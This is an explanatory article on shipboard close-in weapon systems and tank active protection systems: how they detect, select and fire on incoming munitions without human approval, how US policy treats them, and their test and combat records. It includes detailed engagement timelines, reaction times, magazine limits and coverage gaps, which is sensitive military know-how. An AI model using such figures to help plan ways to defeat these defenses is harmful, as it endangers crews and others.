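# Close-in weapon systems and vehicle active protection systems as fully automatic defenses

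## What are these defenses, and why do they fire without waiting for a person?

A close-in weapon system (CIWS), usually a radar-guided rapid-fire gun, is a warship's last defense against missiles and aircraft that have passed its outer defenses. An active protection system (APS) detects anti-tank munitions approaching a tank or other armored vehicle and defeats them before they strike. Examples include the American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper on ships, and the Israeli Trophy and the Russian Arena on tanks. Each can detect a munition, select it as a target and fire at it without a person approving the shot. Phalanx entered service in 1980 and the first vehicle system at about the same time, so fully automatic fire predates the current debate about autonomous weapons by decades.

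These defenses fire without waiting for a person because there isn't time to wait. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article from the US Navy's warfare center at Dahlgren, describes the shipboard weapon as a way to respond faster than a human can. Vehicles have even less time. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) covers 17 models of active protection systems. All of them run the whole sequence from detection to interception unaided, because the attack is over before a person could authorize the shot or even supervise it.

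### One engagement at sea and one on land

The typical target of a CIWS is a sea-skimming missile, an anti-ship missile that flies a few meters above the waves. The curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar for most of its flight, and once it clears the horizon the crew has a minute or so to respond, less if the missile is supersonic. If the ship's longer-range missiles and decoys fail to stop it, Phalanx tracks it by radar, and a computer checks the track against the target criteria, which are programmed tests of range, speed, heading and the like for deciding whether a track is a threat. If the track passes, the gun fires, and the radar then checks whether the missile is still coming. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun fires 4,500 rounds of 20-millimeter ammunition a minute from a magazine of 1,550, which works out to about twenty seconds of firing.

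In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a missile that Houthi forces had fired at it in the Red Sea. RTX, the parent company of Phalanx's maker Raytheon, says in a release that the gun destroyed the missile moments before impact and saved more than 300 sailors (Magazine Industry USA, *Raytheon Wins $205M Contract to Continue Phalanx CIWS Production*). That figure comes from the seller and assumes that a hit would have killed everyone aboard.

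On land the threats are smaller and closer. A rocket-propelled grenade is an unguided rocket that one person fires from the shoulder. A guided anti-tank missile flies farther and corrects its course in flight, under an operator's control or with its own seeker. Both usually carry a shaped charge, an explosive packed behind a hollow metal cone. The explosion squeezes the cone into a thin, very fast jet of metal that can pierce armor far too thick for blast alone. The jet forms well only if the warhead is intact, points at the armor and detonates at the right distance from it. An APS can therefore defeat the warhead by wrecking it, knocking it off its angle or setting it off too early.

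Suppose someone fires a rocket-propelled grenade from a hundred meters away at a tank fitted with Trophy. Dean's *Active protection systems* describes what happens next. Trophy's radar tracks the grenade while a computer works out its path. If the grenade is going to miss, Trophy does not fire, which saves ammunition. If it is going to hit, Trophy detonates a flat plate that throws a cluster of small metal penetrators into the grenade's path, like a shotgun blast, possibly ten meters or more from the vehicle. A linked detection system shows the crew where the shot came from so that they can shoot back. The whole sequence takes well under a second, and the crew makes no real decision until it is over.

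Phalanx and Trophy are both hard-kill systems, which defeat a munition by physically striking, breaking or burning it. Soft-kill systems mislead the munition's sensor or guidance with decoys, smoke or jamming. The German MUSS, for instance, has an infrared jammer and a smoke dispenser. Dean counts 350 sets delivered for the German army's Puma infantry vehicles. Some vehicles carry both hard-kill and soft-kill systems.

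### Origins

Automatic fire control is older than both close-in weapon systems and vehicle active protection systems. SIPRI traces it to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Lab invented during the Second World War, and finds that the operating principle of air defense systems has not changed since. They still measure a target's track and aim from the measurements, though with much better radar and computers.

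The loss of the Israeli destroyer Eilat pushed navies towards a last-ditch automatic gun. Egyptian boats sank it off Port Said on 21 October 1967 with Soviet-made Styx missiles. The ship had served in the British navy in the Second World War and had sunk two Egyptian torpedo boats three months earlier, according to Center for Israel Education's *October 21, 1967*. In Egypt Today's *Memory of the day Israeli destroyer Eilat is sunk*, one boat fired two missiles from inside the harbor, where Eilat's radar could show nothing suspicious. They hit two minutes apart, and another boat fired two more about an hour later. Kojukharov (2005), a Bulgarian naval officer, is more critical of the destroyer's captain, who he says feared only submarines and ignored two missile boats on patrol. The accounts do not fully agree, but their differences matter little for what came next.

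Michael Armstrong, an operations researcher, remarks in Brock University's *Brock’s Armstrong comments on significance of naval turning point anniversary* that no anti-ship cruise missile had sunk a warship before the attack on Eilat. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the news alarmed other navies because their warships had no defense against such missiles. Fleet air defense had until then meant shooting down piloted aircraft. Missiles were smaller, flew fast and low, and were affordable even for small countries. The US Navy worked on missile and gun defenses in parallel, and Phalanx came out of the gun work. General Dynamics had a prototype in 1973, and the operational test followed in 1977. The US Navy dates the start of production to 1978 and the first installation, on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea, to 1980, thirteen years after Eilat was sunk.

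The first APS to enter service was the Soviet Drozd. Research into these systems goes back to the 1950s, and SIPRI dates the oldest system in its survey to 1978. Defense Update's *DROZD Hard-Kill Active Defense System* puts Drozd's first installation, on the T-55AD tank, in 1983. Drozd had two forward-facing radar sensors on the turret and eight 107-millimeter rockets that burst into fragments at a set distance from the tank. It could stop grenades and missiles approaching at 70 to 700 meters a second, but not the much faster solid shot from another tank's gun. It also covered only about 60 degrees in front of the turret, so the crew had to turn the turret to protect the tank from other directions.

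### Scale of use

Kunstmann writes that most large modern warships have some form of CIWS and that Phalanx is the most widely deployed. According to RTX's September 2025 release, Phalanx is on every class of US surface combatant and on the ships of 24 allied nations. Al Defaiya's *Raytheon Wins Phalanx Contract* (2012) reported that more than 890 systems had been built. SIPRI's often-quoted figure of at least 89 countries covers automatic air defense systems of every kind, including long-range land-based missile batteries such as Patriot.

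Vehicle systems are rarer but spreading faster. SIPRI found only ten countries with an APS in 2017 and noted that the United States, a pioneer of the technology, had never formally fielded one. The US Army chose Trophy for its Abrams tanks in 2018, as Breaking Defense (2026) reports, and had received enough sets for 400 tanks by January 2021, according to Dean. Israel puts Trophy on every new Merkava Mark IV tank and Namer troop carrier, according to Israel Ministry of Defense's *Historic Ceremony in Germany Marks the Launch of the First Leopard Tank*. By Dean's count, Trophy's maker, Rafael, had delivered or taken orders for 1,800 systems by January 2024, and a manager of its European joint venture told Janes in November 2023 that production ran at 40 a month. Lithuania, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Croatia joined the buyers in January 2026, in a contract worth about €330 million,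 according to ASDNews' *TROPHY APS has Been Selected by 4 NATO Countries* (2026).

Russia's numbers are harder to establish. The maker of Arena-M, the current version of Arena, told Petrov of Janes in February 2025 that the army's T-90M tank now carries it. In August 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s tank shield shot down seven drones* (2026) reported the first combat in which anyone credited Arena-M with shooting down drones. After the tank ran out of interceptors, Ukrainian crews destroyed it with more drones.

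### Settings, and the two human decisions

Most of these weapons have more than one setting, and the names vary by navy and manufacturer. On standby, the system has power but cannot engage until a person changes the setting. In manual mode, it tracks targets and recommends engagements, but a person must order the shot. In automatic mode, it fires once a target meets its criteria, unless a person stops it. A "hold fire" command blocks or stops an engagement. Human supervision means a person watches an automatic weapon and can stop it but does not approve each shot.

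Policy papers often call manual mode "human in the loop" and supervised automatic mode "human on the loop". SIPRI assumes that ships normally run a CIWS with a human on the loop, since it is the last line of defense, but concedes that little is public about the rules navies follow.

Supervision is much weaker in a tank than on a ship. A sailor at a console may have some seconds to call hold fire. A tank crew can override an APS or shut it down, but not during an interception, which takes a fraction of a second. *Russia's Arena Active Protection System* (1997) puts the time Arena needs to detect and destroy a threat at 0.07 seconds. According to the same text, the commander can override the system and fire it by hand, but it is hard to picture anyone doing this in response to a rocket already in flight. In practice, the crew can supervise the system only between interceptions, when they can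 notice that it is misbehaving and turn it off before it fires again. According to SIPRI, Trophy reportedly shuts down on a vehicle without a crew if the link to the remote operator fails.

Using these weapons involves two decisions that are often confused. The first is whether to switch the system to automatic. A commander decides this ahead of time from what the crew knows about the area, such as whether an attack is likely, whether friendly aircraft are nearby, and whether soldiers are walking beside the tank. The second is whether to fire at a particular object that is seconds from impact, based on little more than a radar track. A person makes both decisions in manual mode but only the first in automatic mode, where the system fires at objects that meet its target criteria.

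A person can decide to use one of these weapons without making the decision to fire. An official who promises that commanders stay in control could mean either decision. Leaving the gun on standby is also a decision, and a captain may have no time to reverse it when a missile appears.

Having a person approve the shot does not guarantee a better decision. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. The crew gave the order, and the weapon was not a CIWS. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the officers, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a combat aircraft descending on them.

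### "Automatic" or "autonomous"

The U.S. Navy's fact sheet uses "automatically" to describe how Phalanx detects, tracks and engages, and a few lines later uses "autonomously" for much the same functions. Other writers treat the choice between the two words as important.

Some people call these weapons "automatic" because they follow a simple rule. The weapon measures a few quantities and compares them with limits that people set beforehand, so someone who knows the limits can roughly predict what will set it off. They reserve "autonomous" for machines that interpret a complicated scene and may surprise their operators. Others call the weapons "autonomous" because the machine picks the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, applies the word to any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage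 targets without further intervention by an operator, regardless of how complex its software is. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organization PAX, similarly describes Goalkeeper and Phalanx as early autonomous weapons, though ones that have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns.

Neither side disputes how Phalanx works, but the definition of "autonomous weapon" determines what a rule would cover. A ban that used the Department of Defense's definition would affect most of the world's large warships unless its drafters wrote an exception, while one that used the narrower definition would not affect them.

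American policy defines autonomous weapons broadly but exempts some defensive ones from senior review. An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and senior approval again before fielding. The policy waives this for "operator-supervised" weapons that engage materiel (objects rather than people) in local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks, including the defense of ships and vehicles with people aboard. A CIWS fits this exemption, so although it counts as autonomous even if it also has a manual mode, it does not need senior review on that ground alone.

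An APS fits less easily into the directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which is one that lets operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A tank crew could hardly prevent an APS from firing the first time it mistakes an object for a threat, though it might prevent a second such mistake. Whether that is enough depends on how the definition is read, because it could require supervision to work within a single shot or only over a whole patrol.

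Officials do not use the terms consistently either. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials and others keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that American policy does not contain. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, a Pentagon official insists that the department's "AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". That is consistent with the directive and with Phalanx only if the gun's computer does not count as AI. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, opens with the complaint that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The 2023 wording may not last, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve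 un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report.

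## How does a shipboard gun decide to fire, and how well does it work?

A Phalanx mount carries its own radars, computer and gun, and it needs little from the ship except electricity, cooling water and a compass heading. According to Naval Gazing, a blog on naval history and technology, the designers used the automation to make a unit that navies could add to existing ships at short notice. However, a mount working alone is limited to what its own radars measure.

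### One engagement, step by step

Two radar antennas sit under the white dome above the gun. The search antenna sweeps around the ship and measures each object's bearing, range, speed, heading and altitude. The computer checks these measurements against the target criteria. In the 1988 Block 1 version, the computer ranks the first six threats at a range of about 9 km, according to NavWeaps.

Once a track passes the tests, the mount swings toward it. At about 8 km, the search radar hands the target over to the tracking antenna, which covers a much smaller patch of sky but measures far more precisely. The latest mounts turn at about 115 degrees a second. At the acceleration NavWeaps gives, swinging the gun from one side of the ship to the other takes just under two seconds. Naval Gazing puts the system's total reaction time to a new target at about three seconds.

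The tracking radar then follows the missile until the computer calculates that a hit is likely enough. In automatic mode, the gun opens fire when the missile is about 2 km away. The bullets leave the barrel at 1,100 meters a second, so the first ones meet a missile flying at 300 meters a second about 1.6 km from the ship. That is close to the maximum effective range of 1,490 meters that NavWeaps lists.

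Other published distances differ. Naval Gazing gives about 5.5 km for detection, 4.2 km for acquisition and 1.8 km for opening fire, while NavWeaps says Block 1 engages at 3.6 km. Some of the difference probably comes from different versions of the gun, and some from the word "engage", which can mean tracking a target or shooting at it. The Federation of American Scientists' *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* lists the range as classified. The 8 km and 2 km figures are best read as round numbers for a typical engagement.

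Unlike older guns, Phalanx uses closed-loop spotting. Its tracking radar follows the outgoing bullets as well as the missile, and its computer works out how far from the missile the bullets will pass and corrects the aim. An ordinary fire-control system measures the target's path, predicts where it will be and aims there. Anything the prediction leaves out, such as wind, a worn barrel or a slight misalignment between radar and gun, sends every round wide in the same direction. Naval Gazing cites an estimate that closed-loop spotting makes the gun about ten times as lethal.

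The gun's designers spread its rounds on purpose to make up for aiming errors, according to *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) by the National Research Council, an American advisory body. Closed-loop spotting moves the middle of that spread onto the missile.

Correcting the gun's aim takes time because the bullets have to travel before the system can measure a miss. Suppose the gun opens fire at 2 km and corrects its aim each time a stream of bullets reaches the missile, and ignore air resistance. Against a missile flying at 300 meters a second, the streams arrive when it is about 1,570, 1,230, 970, 760 and 600 meters from the ship. The gun therefore gets one uncorrected attempt and four corrected ones before the missile is within 500 meters. At 700 meters a second, the distances are 1,220 and 750 meters, so the gun gets only one corrected attempt. The real system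 can estimate a miss while the bullets are still in flight, so it can correct more often, but a fast missile still leaves it much less time to do so.

The bullets are solid tungsten darts with no explosive in them. The National Research Council considers detonating the missile's warhead the only effective way to kill a missile at short range. A missile that only loses a wing close to the ship may still hit it. Naval Gazing says the darts detonate the warhead by piercing it and setting off its fuze. Some of the blog's readers doubt this because a fuze is such a small target, and think the shock of the impact sets off the explosive directly. According to Naval Gazing, the original specification required Phalanx to stop missiles at least 230 yards (210 meters) away, and even at that distance debris and burning fuel can reach the ship.

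The gun can fire continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100 rounds, according to FAS, and at the current rate a 100-round burst lasts 1.3 seconds. Block 1 changed the cease-fire rule so that burst length depends on the type of target, which saves ammunition for later targets. After the gun fires, the radar checks whether the target is still a threat. If the missile is still coming, the gun fires again; otherwise it can turn to the next threat on its list. The check relies on the target's motion, so wreckage falling toward the ship can be mistaken for a live missile, as happened in one fatal exercise.

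### What counts as a target

A contact has to meet several criteria before Phalanx treats it as a threat. The main ones concern its motion:

- **Closing range.** The contact must be getting nearer to the ship. The computer discards anything on its way out.
- **Ability to hit the ship.** If the contact is not heading straight for the ship, the computer works out from its speed and heading whether it could still turn and hit.
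- **Speed.** The contact must be flying faster than a minimum and slower than a maximum. Operators can adjust both limits within a range that the system allows.

The speed limits keep the gun from firing at most birds, boats and slow aircraft, but only if the radar measures speed correctly. Naval Gazing explains that the original version's radar sometimes picked up the motion of a helicopter's blades and greatly overestimated how fast the helicopter was approaching. Block 1's new radar fixed this.

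None of these tests identifies who owns the object, so a friendly jet that flies low and fast toward the ship can meet all three. The usual safeguard for aircraft is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio sends a coded challenge and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers it.

It seems very likely that the Phalanx mount has no IFF of its own, though the only explicit statement that Phalanx does not use IFF comes from a blog, Naval Gazing. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, part of a US Navy training manual, does not mention IFF in its description of the gun. A page later, it mentions IFF as an input to the Ship Self-Defense System, the software that links a ship's radars and weapons. The manufacturer's specification sheet, General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), lists two radars and an infrared camera as the sensors, but no IFF equipment.

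IFF can still affect the decision when the gun is connected to the ship's other systems. The Ship Self-Defense System combines IFF replies with radar tracks, and in its own automatic mode it can fire the ship's weapons. FAS describes a later Phalanx installation in which the ship's command system controls the mount's sensors, its mode and the rules it follows. So whether the gun can recognize a friendly aircraft may depend on the ship.

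An IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly and could stop the gun from firing at it. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that a target is hostile, because neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would reply.

### Automatic, manual and standby

According to the Navy's training text, Phalanx has two main modes, automatic and manual. Another training text, *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, lists the same two for use against aircraft and missiles. In manual mode, the operator fires after the system displays "recommend fire".

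In manual mode, the computer still searches, applies the criteria, chooses the target and aims the gun before the operator decides whether to fire. The value of that decision depends on whether the operator has information the radar doesn't provide, for instance that a friendly aircraft is due back from that direction. He may well have it, because one of the two control panels is in the combat information center, where the crew gathers reports from all the ship's sensors. The other is a local panel for the mount. On the current version, Block 1B, the operator can also look at the target through an infrared camera.

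Standby requires more of the crew than manual mode, in which an operator gets a recommendation and presses a control. On standby, the crew has to realize by some other means that an attack is under way and change the setting before the three-second reaction time begins.

The order "hold fire" works as a veto. FAS's *Gunnery Officer*, a set of notes on US naval gunnery, defines it as not opening fire, or stopping if the gun has begun. "Check fire" is a pause in which the crew keeps the firing solution (the calculated aim) and stays ready to resume. "Cease fire" stops the shooting and drops the solution, though tracking continues. These are general orders for guns of all kinds, and Phalanx's controls may not match them exactly. For Phalanx, the training text describes a manual override that lets an operator disengage a target.

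An operator's veto works best before the first shot. At 75 rounds a second, if the operator takes one second to notice a mistake and react, the gun has already fired 75 rounds.

### The time budget

*Close-In Weapon System Radar* describes subsonic anti-ship cruise missiles that fly at about nine-tenths of the speed of sound and supersonic ones that fly at more than twice the speed of sound. Near the sea, these speeds are about 300 and 700 meters a second. The table shows how much time each speed leaves for an engagement, using rounded distances of 8 km for the hand-over and 2 km for opening fire. It uses 500 meters as the end of useful shooting because the National Research Council rates the gun's effectiveness as low inside that distance.

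| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 8 km to impact | 27 s | 11 s |
| Time from 2 km to impact | 6.7 s | 2.9 s |
| Firing time between 2 km and 500 m | 5 s | 2.1 s |
| Rounds fired in that time | 375 | 160 |
| Rounds left to fire if an operator takes 2 s to approve | 225 | 11 |

The last row is the best argument for automatic mode, and the argument is much stronger for fast missiles than for slow ones. Against a subsonic missile, an alert operator who takes two seconds to approve the shot loses the chance to fire 150 rounds but still has time for more than one burst. Against a supersonic missile, the same delay loses nearly all the rounds, and even a one-second delay leaves time for only about 85. These figures are for an operator who is already at the panel and expecting an attack.

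Supervised automatic mode gives the operator more time to think than manual mode does, although the ship fires by default if the operator is unsure. A subsonic missile takes 20 seconds to fly from 8 km to 2 km, and a supersonic one takes nearly nine. In automatic mode, the operator can use that time to check the track and call hold fire. In manual mode, the recommendation to fire comes at about the moment when the gun should be firing.

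During the three-second reaction time, the slower missile covers 900 meters and the faster one 2,100. If the search radar detects a supersonic missile late, for example at 4 km because of rough seas or jamming, the gun is ready to fire only when the missile is 1.9 km away. That leaves no time for a person to intervene or for a second attempt to acquire the target.

Time is more of a limit than ammunition, at least against a single missile. The magazine holds enough for 21 seconds of fire, several times what any one engagement in the table uses. The number of targets it covers depends on how many rounds the gun fires at each. The magazine holds enough for fifteen 100-round bursts. Naval Gazing estimates that the original 980-round magazine was enough for about five targets, or nearly 200 rounds each. At that rate, today's magazine would cover seven or eight. The National Research Council lists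 a burst of 500 rounds, and the magazine holds enough for three of those.

Reloading takes too long to do during an attack. Two sailors needed 10 to 30 minutes to reload the original version, according to NavWeaps. Block 1 cut this to less than five minutes, but even a subsonic missile flies 90 km in five minutes.

Stopping several missiles at once is harder. If two supersonic missiles arrive together, a single mount has 2.1 seconds of useful firing time for both, even with a full magazine, and it has to turn from one to the other in between. A second mount helps if it can point in the right direction.

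### Goalkeeper and other designs

The Dutch Goalkeeper goes through the same steps with a bigger gun. Its maker, Signaal, now Thales Nederland, built it around the seven-barrel 30-millimeter cannon of the American A-10 attack aircraft. A search radar on the mount finds contacts and a computer ranks them. A tracking radar then takes over, using two frequency bands at once to help it follow sea-skimming missiles, whose echoes also bounce off the water and can cause errors in the measured height. The gun fires 70 rounds a second, and the system assesses the result and moves on to the next target. It can do all this without an operator's approval.

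Goalkeeper's magazine holds about 1,190 rounds, enough for 17 seconds of firing, which is four seconds less than Phalanx's. But each round is much heavier than a 20-millimeter one, so it loses speed more slowly and does more damage when it hits. Goalkeeper weighs nearly ten tons and takes up space below the deck, whereas Phalanx weighs six tons and bolts onto the deck.

The most often quoted performance figure for Goalkeeper is 5.5 seconds from detection to kill against a missile flying at twice the speed of sound. In that scenario the gun opens fire at 1,500 meters and destroys the missile 300 meters from the ship. At 700 meters a second, this implies detection at a little over 4 km and 1.7 seconds of firing, or about 120 rounds. Even in this scenario the margin is small, since wreckage moving at that speed would cover the last 300 meters in less than half a second.

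The U.S. Navy calls Phalanx the only deployed CIWS that performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment, and General Dynamics makes the same claim in nearly the same words. But Goalkeeper seems to perform all of these functions too. The claim better describes how Phalanx differs from systems that divide these functions among several pieces of equipment around the ship, as NavWeaps says many do.

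The Soviet-designed AK-630 is still the standard Russian close-in gun. It has six 30-millimeter barrels and fires up to about 5,000 rounds a minute, but its radar sits elsewhere on the ship and often directs two mounts. A later Russian system, Kashtan, puts two such guns and short-range missiles on the same mount. China's Type 730 looks much like Goalkeeper, with seven 30-millimeter barrels and its sensors on the mount. Its successor, the Type 1130, has eleven barrels and a reported rate of about 10,000 rounds a minute. These rates are a poor measure of how often the guns hit, and neither country has published test results that would allow a comparison with Phalanx.

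In the discussion under Naval Gazing's article, readers point to Italian guns that, instead of relying on a high rate of fire, use fewer, larger shells with proximity fuzes. These shells explode near the missile and spray it with fragments, so they don't need a direct hit, but they still have to do enough damage to bring the missile down.

According to Seaforces Online's *Mk-15 CIWS*, SeaRAM keeps the search and tracking radar, infrared camera and threat evaluation of Phalanx Block 1B but replaces the gun with a launcher for eleven Rolling Airframe Missiles. These small guided missiles can home on the incoming missile's radar signals and then on its heat. SeaRAM decides to fire in much the same way as Phalanx but intercepts the target farther away. The National Research Council gives the missile's best range as 0.8 to 5 km, which it covers in 3 to 10 seconds.

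SeaRAM addresses two of the gun's weaknesses. Debris from a missile destroyed at 3 km is far less likely to reach the ship, and a guided missile can follow a target that turns, while a gun's bullets go where the target would have been had it not turned. But SeaRAM has only eleven shots, and a gun is more useful inside its minimum range. Kunstmann treats gun, missile and mixed systems as three kinds of CIWS, and the US Navy continues to use both Phalanx and SeaRAM.

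### Results in tests

Phalanx did well in its early trials. In 1975 the US Navy put a prototype on the empty hulk of the destroyer Alfred A. Cunningham and fired several kinds of missile at the ship. According to NavWeaps, the gun destroyed all of them before they hit. During the 1977 trials aboard USS Bigelow, it picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy jamming. Naval Gazing reports that Block 1 later intercepted 155-millimeter artillery shells, which are much smaller than a missile.

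The National Research Council's 2001 assessment is less favorable. It confirms that Phalanx had hit Exocet and Harpoon missiles, two common subsonic types, in exercises, but rates the gun as weak beyond a few kilometers and inside 500 meters, and as limited against maneuvering targets. Closed-loop spotting doesn't solve the problem of maneuvering, because a correction based on the most recent bullets relies on the missile continuing to fly as it did. The Block 1A upgrade of the 1990s gave the gun a faster computer, partly to cope with such targets.

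None of these accounts gives a hit rate, so they don't show what share of incoming missiles Phalanx stops. Exercises also tend to make a defensive weapon look more effective than it would be in combat, because the crew knows a target is coming, the gun is on and working, and the organizers choose a target that won't endanger anyone if the gun misses.

How well the gun protects a ship depends heavily on how often it is in working order. NavWeaps cites Navy readiness data for 1997 to 1999 in which Phalanx was available between 72 and 81 percent of the time. The site attributes these figures to Block 1B, but that version first went to sea in 1999, so the label is probably wrong. If the figures are roughly right for the guns of that period, a ship with a single mount was without a working Phalanx about a quarter of the time. On a ship with two mounts, both would be out of action 4 to 8 percent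 of the time, assuming their faults were unrelated. If only one of the two was working, it could not cover every direction, because each mount turns only about 150 degrees to either side.

By the late 1990s the US Navy seemed ready to phase out Phalanx. The National Research Council reports that the Rolling Airframe Missile had replaced it on the largest ships, and Naval Gazing says that new destroyers were to go without it. Then suicide bombers in a small boat attacked USS Cole in 2000, which revived interest in a gun that could also shoot at boats. Phalanx stayed on many ships for that reason, which had little to do with how well it stopped missiles.

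### The combat record at sea

Ships carrying Phalanx have rarely come under missile attack, and the gun shot down no hostile missiles in its first 44 years of service. Naval Gazing describes the cases. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles struck the frigate USS Stark while its Phalanx was on standby. In 1991 Iraq fired two Silkworm missiles at the battleship USS Missouri, but neither came close enough to set off the ship's guns. A later analysis found that a Phalanx had been tracking and would have fired if the ship had been threatened. In 2016 the missiles fired at the destroyers USS Mason and USS Nitze off Yemen also did not come close enough to set off the guns.

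This record reflects a lack of opportunities more than failures. Only the Stark's gun had a clear chance to stop a missile, and it was not on. The Missouri case is mildly encouraging, since the target criteria appear to have prevented unnecessary fire.

The land version has seen more action. The US Army took it to Iraq in 2005 to shoot down rockets and mortar shells aimed at its bases. Naval Gazing calls it quite effective there and says that at least 40 systems were in use at the peak. Because the land version has the same basic radar and gun, this is some evidence that the mechanism works outside a test range, though a mortar shell follows a predictable arc and does not skim the waves as many anti-ship missiles do.

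USS Gravely made the first kill at sea on 30 January 2024. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced that the Houthis had fired a missile at about 11:30 p.m. local time and that the ship had shot it down without damage or injuries. The announcement did not name the weapon, but Ziezulewicz (2024), in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, quotes an unnamed senior defense official confirming that the ship had used Phalanx. RTX's *Last line of defense* calls this the gun's first engagement at sea. The Navy's story about the ship's return, Naval Surface Forces Atlantic's *USS Gravely Returns from Unprecedented Deployment* (2024), does not mention the shot.

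A nautical mile is 1,852 meters, which a subsonic missile covers in about six seconds. Phalanx opens fire at roughly that range, so the distance doesn't suggest that the gun was late, but something had gone wrong earlier. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* cites officials who told CNN that American destroyers had intercepted previous missiles at eight miles or more. Nobody has explained publicly why the Gravely's longer-range missiles did not stop this one. The official who spoke to Ziezulewicz declined to say, but he rejected the idea that the Houthis had become more sophisticated. The ship carries only one Phalanx, toward the stern, so it had no second one to fall back on.

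None of these accounts specifies whether the gun was in automatic mode. That would be the natural setting for a ship that had been under threat for months, but there was also time to use manual mode. An operator waiting for "recommend fire" could have approved the shot and still had three or four seconds of firing left. The Gravely's escape shows that Phalanx can stop a real anti-ship missile, but not that the ship would have been lost if a person had needed to approve the shot. People who cite the case in favor of automatic fire need evidence that the gun was in that mode.

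American warships came under attack many more times during the fighting with Iran in 2026, but no further kill can safely be credited to Phalanx. On 7 May, Iranian forces launched missiles, drones and small boats at the destroyers Truxtun, Rafael Peralta and Mason in the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM (2026) said that it had "eliminated inbound threats" and that nothing had hit the ships, which could mean that missiles, guns, aircraft or jammers stopped the attack. In September, after ballistic missile attacks on a carrier and a destroyer, CENTCOM (2026) said that the two ships had "successfully evaded" them, and it used the same verb for a later attack on another warship. "Evaded" suggests that the ships got out of the way or that the missiles missed, so it is not evidence that a gun shot them down.

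Bahtic (2026), in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*, gives the most specific tally, reporting that the USS Spruance shot down twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its deployment, again without naming the weapons. Phalanx may have shot down some of them. The official announcement about the Gravely didn't name the gun either, so the omission is weak evidence that the Spruance didn't use it. The gun's confirmed total at sea is still one missile, which was probably subsonic, so the supersonic column of the table remains untested in combat.

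## How does a tank's active protection system stop a rocket, and how well does it work?

Vehicle active protection systems have a much longer combat record than shipboard guns. The Israeli military estimates that Trophy has stopped thousands of anti-tank munitions since October 2023, while Phalanx has one confirmed kill at sea. Nearly every figure for vehicle systems, however, comes from the companies that make them or the armies that use them. Vehicle systems also have less time and space to work in than shipboard guns. Many engagements last less than half a second and end so close to the vehicle that its armor has to absorb whatever is left of the munition.

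### From detection to interception

Trophy has radar antennas around the turret, a computer, and a launcher with an automatic loader. The antennas cover the full circle, so the crew doesn't have to turn the turret toward the threat as Drozd crews did. According to *Trophy Active Protection and Hostile Fire Detection System for Armored Vehicles* (2022), a brochure from Trophy's American supplier, Leonardo DRS, the system handles guided missiles, rocket-propelled grenades, recoilless-rifle rounds and the shaped-charge shells that tanks fire.

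When the radar detects a fast object, the computer first classifies it, because a guided missile may change course while an unguided grenade won't. The radar then measures the object's position repeatedly, and the computer uses these measurements to predict whether and where the object will hit the vehicle.

This prediction gets more accurate as the munition gets closer. If the computer's estimate of a grenade's heading is off by one degree at 50 meters, the predicted impact point is off by almost 0.9 meters, which matters on a tank less than four meters wide. At 15 meters, the same error moves the point by only 0.26 meters. Waiting therefore makes the decision more accurate but leaves less time to act on it.

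If the computer predicts a miss, Trophy doesn't fire, which according to Leonardo DRS reduces the chance of hurting someone nearby. Guided missiles make this decision harder because an operator can steer one wide of the tank and turn it back late. A missile that looks like a miss at 500 meters may still hit, so the computer has to keep checking its path for as long as Trophy can still respond. Even when Trophy doesn't fire, it sends the shooter's position to the digital map that the crew shares with other vehicles.

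If the computer predicts a hit, the launcher points at where the grenade will be and detonates the plate that throws the penetrators. The timing has to be precise, because a grenade flying at 250 meters a second moves 25 centimeters every millisecond. If the penetrators fly at 1,500 meters a second, they need about 7 milliseconds to reach a point 10 meters away, and the grenade moves 1.7 meters in that time. A timing error of 2 milliseconds would put the center of the cluster half a meter from the target, which is a good reason to fire a spread of penetrators instead of a single one.

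Leonardo DRS claims that in most cases Trophy neutralizes the warhead without setting it off. Otherwise, the warhead explodes early, and the tank's armor has to stop what remains of the jet and the fragments.

### How much time there is

A grenade traveling at 250 meters a second reaches a tank 100 meters away in 0.4 seconds. To hit it 10 meters from the tank, Trophy has 0.36 seconds to detect and intercept it. If someone fires the grenade from across a street 30 meters wide, it arrives in 0.12 seconds. A person needs about 0.2 seconds just to react to a flash of light, before making any judgment about it.

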